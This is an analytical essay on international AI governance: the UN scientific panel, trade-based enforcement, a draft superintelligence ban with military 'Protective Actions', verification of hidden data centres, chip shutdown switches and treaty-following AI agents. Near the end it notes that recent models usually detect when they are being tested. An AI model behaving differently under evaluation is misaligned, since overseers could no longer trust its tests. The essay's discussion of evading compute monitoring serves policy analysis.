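Enforcement also depends on politics. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months but left the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models unchanged. Those powers are only four months old, so it is too early to say how firmly the Commission will use them.

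### Establishing facts

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). The report found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. The panel's leaders made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

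The report may already have influenced what diplomats talk about. Governments that sent their views to the UN before the July meeting ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Some specialists in a later discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought the report had extended the UN's attention to safety and security. There is no sign yet that the report has changed what any government does.

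Shared facts help most when governments disagree about the evidence, but such disagreement may not be the main obstacle here. The United States objected to the panel before it had reported anything. According to Inquirer Plus, an American representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," although the panel has no power to take authority from governments.

### Definitions that become law

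International bodies that cannot impose penalties have had a clearer effect on definitions. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The OECD cannot make anyone use this definition, but EU legislators put nearly the same words into the AI Act, the Council of Europe used them in its convention, and Colorado adopted a close variant in its 2024 AI law. A company can now be fined in Europe partly because its product fits a definition that the OECD helped to write.

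A body without enforcement powers can write standards that another institution later enforces, as happened with food. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963, publishes voluntary standards for such things as pesticide residues and the labelling of tinned fish. When governments founded the WTO in 1995, they agreed to base many of their own rules on international standards, including those of Codex. This allowed the WTO to enforce Codex standards, although Codex itself gained no new powers. The EU, for example, allowed only one species, common around Europe, to be sold as sardines, while Codex also accepted a Peruvian species if the label said where it came from. Peru complained to the WTO and won in 2002, and the EU changed its rule the next year.

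No national law has yet copied a numerical threshold for AI from an international body. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while a 2025 California law uses 10²⁶. An international body could help legislators choose one number and revise it as training becomes more efficient.

### Reporting incidents and exposing breaches

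The OECD has run a public monitor of AI incidents since 2023, and in 2025 it proposed a common format for reporting them. If regulators in Japan and Canada record the same details, they can see that the same product has failed in both countries. But the monitor draws on news reports, so it will miss an accident inside a laboratory unless the company discloses it or a journalist finds out. G7 leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents in June 2026, but did not make it compulsory.

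Publicity can also expose a broken promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised governments that they would be open about how they test their most advanced models. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published the first safety details only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise, which Google denied. The accusation was hard to prove because the promise set no deadline for publication, and Google faced no penalty. Without the promise, though, the parliamentarians would have had weaker grounds for complaint.

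The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gets much stronger results from publicity. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Although it does not ask governments to punish listed countries, banks become more careful about doing business there. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Pakistan passed a series of laws to get off the list and was removed in 2022.

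Much of this resembles the pressure investors put on countries that broke their promise to the IMF. The Task Force needs no penalties of its own because banks impose the cost and each country's grade follows from detailed standards and inspections. No AI body produces anything comparable. If an AI body graded governments on how well they supervise AI companies, a bad grade would matter only if investors, insurers or customers had a reason to act on it.

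### Preparation or substitute?

Supporters of weak international bodies argue that these bodies help governments prepare for stronger rules. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required little more than doing research and sharing information. Two years later many of them agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which included binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals and restrictions on trade with non-members. They already had a forum, a group of experts, and officials who knew one another.

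Something similar has happened with AI on a smaller scale. The companies at Seoul promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In 2025 California required the largest developers to do so, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies could hardly say the task was impossible, because several were already doing it. Legislators might have passed the law anyway, but the voluntary promise probably made it easier to pass.

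Critics reply that a weak body can give governments an excuse to do nothing more. Governments could not agree on a treaty to protect forests at the 1992 Earth Summit. They kept talking and in 2000 created the United Nations Forum on Forests, which still has not produced a binding treaty. In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics*, the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov (2020) argues that governments deliberately denied the forum any power to make policy, and that it serves to hide their failure and relieve public pressure.

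AI offers some evidence for this too. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain wants international principles before it passes a dedicated AI law, so the Manchester Compact could delay rules that Parliament could pass alone. *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Figueroa, 2025) objects that the Council of Europe's convention restates what governments had already agreed and leaves enforcement to states, some of which are far weaker than the companies they are supposed to control.

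The autonomous weapons talks fit the critics' account best. Armies have kept developing the weapons throughout the twelve years of talks. JURIST reports that a campaign group, Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. These states could negotiate elsewhere, as others did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. The 98 states have a reason to wait as long as the official talks seem to be making progress. But a separate treaty would not bind the states building the most advanced autonomous weapons, so waiting is not necessarily a mistake.

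The efforts to reach treaties on ozone and forests differed mainly in what powerful states wanted. The United States already restricted some uses of ozone-depleting chemicals and wanted its competitors to do the same, while several large timber producers opposed a forest treaty. The weak ozone convention made the next step faster but was not the reason states wanted to take it. On autonomous weapons, the United States still prefers voluntary norms and Russia says existing law is enough. The experts' two-year deadline is therefore unlikely to produce a binding treaty unless one of those governments changes its mind, as the United States did about blinding lasers in 1995.

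### Using trade to enforce AI standards

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for an international body to have influence without imposing penalties itself. Governments would agree on minimum standards for supervising civilian AI and create an International AI Organization, which would inspect countries rather than companies and certify those whose regulators applied the standards. Certified countries would then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them. National customs officers would enforce this form of outcasting. A country might have to adopt both the import and export restrictions to obtain its own certificate.

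Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards, but national governments decide whose aircraft may land. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart did not meet the standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico had reformed its aviation law. Mexico's airlines wanted the routes, so nobody had to threaten the country through the UN.

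But AI is harder to stop than planes. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car door which AI model helped to design it. Inspectors would have to trace software through long supply chains, and anyone can copy a model whose maker has published it. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Some of the tracking systems needed may be built for other reasons. Tanner and colleagues describe an American plan to track shipments of semiconductors and critical minerals, starting with a pilot project in Panama's ports. The plan is meant to speed up trusted shipments, but customs officers could use similar records to hold back others.

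Hatz reviews a related proposal called Chips for Peace, in which a group of states would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict other states' access to key inputs. Critics object that a club of technologically advanced countries could deepen global inequality, as they say the nuclear regime has done. Sharing benefits might answer part of this objection. It would also give poorer countries a selfish reason to join, since the threat of losing access to chips gives them no such reason if they could never afford many.

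Trade restrictions would work best against a medium-sized country that needs foreign chips and customers. Like other kinds of outcasting, they would work worst against the most powerful countries, in this case the United States and China. China is already trying to make its own advanced chips, and every restriction gives it another reason to do so. The United States controls many of the inputs that other countries would want to withhold, so a certification scheme could do little to restrain it without its consent.

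## Would a treaty limiting advanced AI need credible force?

Trade restrictions could do little to restrain the United States or China, so some of the people who most fear advanced AI want a treaty backed by military force. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, argued for one in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) condemned the attack and argued that only a worldwide ban could stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Critics replied that international law could not prevent this either.

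### Why the ban would have to hold everywhere

Yudkowsky uses taxes as an example. The state can jail people who refuse to pay, but they know this in advance and can avoid jail by paying. He thinks force is lawlike when people can predict and avoid it, and when it comes from a few known sources. An attack on an executive doesn't meet these conditions, and he thinks it also achieves nothing, because if one AI company closed, others would buy the chips and hire the researchers.

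Local laws would not help. Closing one coal plant prevents a little warming, but stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only slightly postpone the day when everybody dies. If Iceland alone let companies keep improving AI, a superintelligence built there could still kill people everywhere else.

Yudkowsky therefore wants governments to gather the specialised chips used to train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country defied the ban and diplomacy failed, he thinks other countries should destroy its data centre with conventional weapons. In his example, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He argues that the United States and China should tell North Korea plainly that they are frightened enough to strike, and he doubts that it would respond with nuclear weapons.

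Yudkowsky hopes that a clear warning would make a strike on a data centre unnecessary. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite warnings as a sign of weakness. Yudkowsky rules out nuclear strikes on data centres but would accept some risk of nuclear war. In his 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he urged diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange".

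Most treaties can survive some cheating. The gas ban remained useful after Iraq broke it, as did the Non-Proliferation Treaty after North Korea left. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, an AI treaty could fail completely the first time anyone broke it, so the case for enforcing it is stronger than for treaties on whaling or tariffs.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that states can be capricious too, especially when they make exceptions to their own rules. If great powers struck whichever data centres they disliked, their force would be neither predictable nor avoidable.

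### Is international law a fiction?

The most thorough critic agreed with Yudkowsky about private violence and the danger of superintelligence, but called international law largely a fiction when states' interests diverge sharply. The critic's main examples were North Korea's bomb and the Budapest Memorandum. Commenters answered that the Non-Proliferation Treaty seemed to have delayed North Korea, and that Ukraine eventually received large amounts of military aid. Neither side's examples settle much, because the treaty caused only part of the delay and the memorandum did not prevent the invasion.

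The critic's better argument was about incentives. Both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear war, so neither needed a treaty to stop it from starting one. But a government has an enormous incentive to cheat if it expects the first superintelligence to bring outright victory and prevent any retaliation. The critic thought this expectation was probably wrong, but governments act on what they believe. One commenter doubted that many leaders believe it, since most people in national security see AI as a source of better weapons and surveillance. That is only partly reassuring, because leaders who came to take superintelligence seriously might recognize its advantages before its dangers.

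Another commenter pointed out that nuclear weapons cost money to maintain, while advanced AI would make money. An AI treaty would therefore require governments to give up income as well as military power, which makes it harder to keep than a limit on missiles.

The critic also doubted that governments would follow through on enforcement. Governments often commit to the maximum and then partly back down, and an AI treaty might require them to confront nuclear-armed states repeatedly. A commenter cited the decades of sanctions on Iran as evidence that governments can persist. The sanctions do show that, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so they are little evidence of how governments would act against a country that does.

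The critic argued that uranium is much easier to police than computing. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and enrichment plants give off heat, vibration and radioactive traces. An AI developer could spread the work over ordinary processors in many buildings, or find a method that needs fewer chips. A commenter replied that training needs fast connections between chips, and asked what share of the world's processors such a project would take, though neither of them gave a figure. If it was close to 1 per cent, somebody would probably notice.

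The critic concluded that a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because careful companies would stop while dictatorships carried on in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. A commenter thought that even a flawed one would delay advanced AI by at least a decade, since rivals would need that long to catch up. But Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a decade is plausible only if the treaty also stopped most Chinese development or kept chips from Chinese developers.

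The most direct reply to the slogan accepted it, arguing that treaties, like domestic laws, are real to the degree that a credible threat of enforcement backs them. Many domestic laws go unenforced, which causes unfairness and disorder, but nobody concludes that countries should stop legislating. As a general theory, this leaves out the courts, habits and officials that keep governments to some of their promises. It fits an AI ban better, because those influences are probably too slow and too weak to stop a government that expects to win everything.

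### A draft treaty with force in it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They admit that neither government is worried enough to agree to it yet, and suggest starting with joint declarations and shared information.

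The draft limits how many calculations a developer may use to train a model. Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² calculations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must show its code and data to the coalition's technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training, except for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars that the technical body declares safe. The 10²⁴ ceiling is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's ceiling.

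The draft treaty would give members 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared, monitored data centres. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could still own their chips and use them to run existing models. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because developers could otherwise use it to get round the ceiling.

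If one member suspects another of a breach, the suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council can then order an inspection, which the suspect must allow within 24 hours. If the council finds a breach, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. This is much faster than the usual three-month wait before a state can suspend a treaty over a breach.

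Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a member must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

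Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. This could hurt them, because the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used for AI. The draft also lets members take Protective Actions against non-members. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The other members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

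These provisions have serious gaps. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, even when one of them is the suspect. China could therefore block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block a finding against itself. But any member may use force on what it considers credible evidence, and the council reviews the attack only later, when the attacker may have a veto.

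The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that trained a model slightly over the limit could give other countries a legal excuse for a strike. The only barrier would be the requirement that force be necessary and proportionate.

A strike on a non-member would have a particularly weak legal basis. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Members can promise one another not to object to a strike, but they cannot consent to it on behalf of a country that never joined. The draft's examples of past enforcement include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. None of these targets had nuclear weapons, so the examples do not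 show that anyone would bomb a data centre in nuclear-armed North Korea, let alone China.

### An agreement that relies on reputation

Finke imagines a milder agreement among China and the members of NATO. It would also cap training, but AI would keep improving through better data and methods. The parties could not switch off one another's chips, so great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

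Finke would also make the agreement easier to leave. He argues that governments with too little freedom to withdraw are more likely to cheat, especially if nobody can stop them. His agreement would last five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation worked out when development could safely resume. A party could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for example if an outsider was about to catch up. Finke chose four months because that was roughly the shortest time anyone had taken to complete a frontier AI data centre.

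Reputation gives countries only a weak reason to comply with a treaty limiting advanced AI. Finke says reputation would be most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with countries without it, which he considers uncertain. A country with superintelligence might not need anyone else's goods, loans or promises. Even Guzman expects reputation to change only close decisions.

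But Finke also assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. That fear probably does more than reputation to hold his agreement together. He chose pessimistic assumptions about enforcement to test whether an agreement could work without it, but the answer seems to depend on governments being this afraid, which is an optimistic assumption.

### How much punishment would deter a cheat?

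In the repeated game, restraint is harder to sustain when cheating brings larger gains and other states respond more slowly. It breaks down if the winner can never be punished. In an AI race, a state that cheats could also destroy itself. A rough calculation can combine these factors.

Suppose that a government values winning with superintelligence at 100, counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, and values continued restraint by everyone at zero. Let p be the chance it sees of a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence, and q the chance that it would finish before others could stop it. If they stop it in time, they impose a punishment that costs it C. If it finishes, nobody can punish it. Cheating then pays when

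q × [100(1 − p) − 1,000p] > (1 − q) × C.

| Chance of catastrophe, as the government sees it | Chance of finishing before others can stop it | Punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 801 |
| 1% | 50% | 89 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 90% | 405 |
| 5% | 50% | 45 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 10% | Any | None |

The following numbers are invented, but they illustrate why early detection matters so much. If a government sees a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of finishing in time, only a punishment nearly as bad as the catastrophe would deter it. If early detection cuts its chance of finishing to 10 per cent, sanctions might be enough. If the government is sure to finish, no threat of later punishment can deter it.

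An air strike can both hurt a violator and deny it the gains of a breach, by destroying the data centre before the work is done. Sanctions only hurt the violator, and too slowly to matter if it needs just a few months to finish. The case for force therefore depends mainly on its ability to interrupt a breach, and any other way of interrupting one would work as well.

A country that had to build a large data centre would give others time to act. According to Finke, the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. But Scher and colleagues would leave existing data centres standing, so a country that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. They accept this because the chips have many safe uses. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more.

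### If leaders believed that everyone would lose

With these numbers, a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent would not cheat even if it was certain to finish first. Miotti argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every leader agreed, a treaty might need hardly any punishment. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumed values. If a government thought catastrophe would be only twice as bad as winning would be good, it would cheat unless it put the risk above one in three.

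Fear of a disaster has not stopped companies from developing advanced AI. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25 per cent, and report that Elon Musk joined the race partly because he thought it would happen without him. Neither position is irrational. The calculation above assumed that everyone else would hold back, but if a rival will build superintelligence anyway, a country that holds back is exposed to much the same catastrophe and gives up the chance of winning.

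Game theorists call it an assurance problem when each country would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the others will too. A country in that position needs proof of what its rivals are doing more than it needs a way to punish them. Verification might therefore be enough to sustain a treaty among governments that all fear advanced AI.

Fear of superintelligence also changes which threats are credible. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the unratified SALT II limits partly because each could answer extra missiles with its own. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone could not credibly threaten to answer a breach by building its own. It could more credibly threaten to attack the violator's data centre, as Yudkowsky proposes, because it would consider letting the violator continue worse than war.

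That threat would most likely be aimed at a country that did not share the fear. Scher and colleagues want force available for use against governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. The threat would be believable against a small country without nuclear weapons, though a lack of chips might stop such a country first. It would be much less believable between the United States and China. A leader who was certain of extinction might risk nuclear war to prevent it, but one who put the chance at 10 per cent might well wait for better evidence.

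### Finding a hidden data centre

A verification system has to establish whether declared data centres are doing what their owners say and whether anyone has undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

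To check a declared data centre, inspectors could work out how much computing its chips can do in a month, then repeat a sample of the declared jobs on a small computer that both sides trust and compare the results. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all of that capacity, too little is left for a large secret training run. Power readings would help show whether the chips had done more work than the owner declared.

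*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones could still run a model to answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could do this mostly with existing technology and without seeing any code.

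Many other verification methods are further off. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the technical methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the equipment-based methods until engineers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge workforce, yet outsiders learned its scale only when an insider defected.

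Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. The table shows what Scher and colleagues think governments could find, alongside how long training at a hidden site would take. The times assume well-connected H100 chips running at half their maximum speed.

| Hidden chips | Could other governments find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 200 years |
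| 100 | Hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A thousand hidden chips could exceed the draft treaty's computing limit in under two weeks, and it is uncertain whether foreign governments would find them. The draft deliberately sets this limit low, so exceeding it would not mean building superintelligence. To reach 10²⁶ operations in a few months, a violator would need either about 10,000 chips in one place, which intelligence agencies could probably find, or many small sites working together. Scher and Thiergart worry about the small sites, so they would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret buildings.

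The weakest assumption here is that dangerous AI will keep needing thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what nearly 4,000 do today. If the amount fell to a sixth each year, this would take about three years. The draft restricts research for this reason, but research is even harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, and that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge. Developing a new approach might take only a few of these people and some ordinary computers.

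The draft is also partly out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. Inspectors would now probably also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more intrusive.

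### Switches inside the chips

If each side could turn off the other's chips, it could interrupt a breach without bombing anyone. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside monitored data centres that would let the United States or China permanently shut down the other's machines. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Or countries could put their chips in a third country, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

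Such a switch would be faster than sanctions and could work against a nuclear power. In the calculation above, it would reduce the cheat's chance of finishing, so a small punishment could be enough. Scher and colleagues left these options out of their main text, and Finke assumes they do not exist.

The switches work only if a country cannot disable a device in its own building. A government has skilled engineers and as much time as it likes. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop good protections against a capable state that feared getting caught. They think fitting the protections to existing chips could then take another one to two years. Chips without a switch would remain a problem, and China already makes some of its own chips.

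Governments would also have to agree on who may use the switch. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. The switch would be useless if the accused country had to approve, but without that requirement its rivals could shut down an economy that depends on AI during a quarrel about something else. Similarly, a country could stop renewing licences simply because relations had worsened. A government might be more willing to risk sanctions later than to give a rival that power now.

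### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments may soon use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, for much of their military, economic and intelligence work. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes designing these agents to obey their government except when an instruction would violate a particular treaty. For example, an agent would refuse a ministry's order to hide a training run if hiding it would violate the treaty.

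AI agents that refused to violate the treaty would prevent a breach instead of punishing it, and this could work even when foreign governments had no way to retaliate. If AI did most of a country's AI research, such refusals would also deprive a secret project of its staff. The treaty would have to say how agents should interpret unclear wording. The options discussed in the proposal are the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and special tribunals.

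An AI agent's refusal helps only if the government cannot turn to another agent. A state that wanted to cheat could train one without the restriction, or remove the restriction from a copy. Other countries would therefore need to know which models it was running and where, which would be difficult if it had hidden data centres. Tests of the approved agents might also mislead those countries because, as Yudkowsky notes, the latest models usually detect when somebody is testing them.

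The proposal works only if developers can reliably make an agent obey a text. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Developers who could reliably make a superintelligence obey a treaty would have solved much of the problem that led Yudkowsky to propose a ban. Until then, the method is better suited to the weaker agents that would help governments carry out a treaty than to the systems the treaty is meant to prevent.
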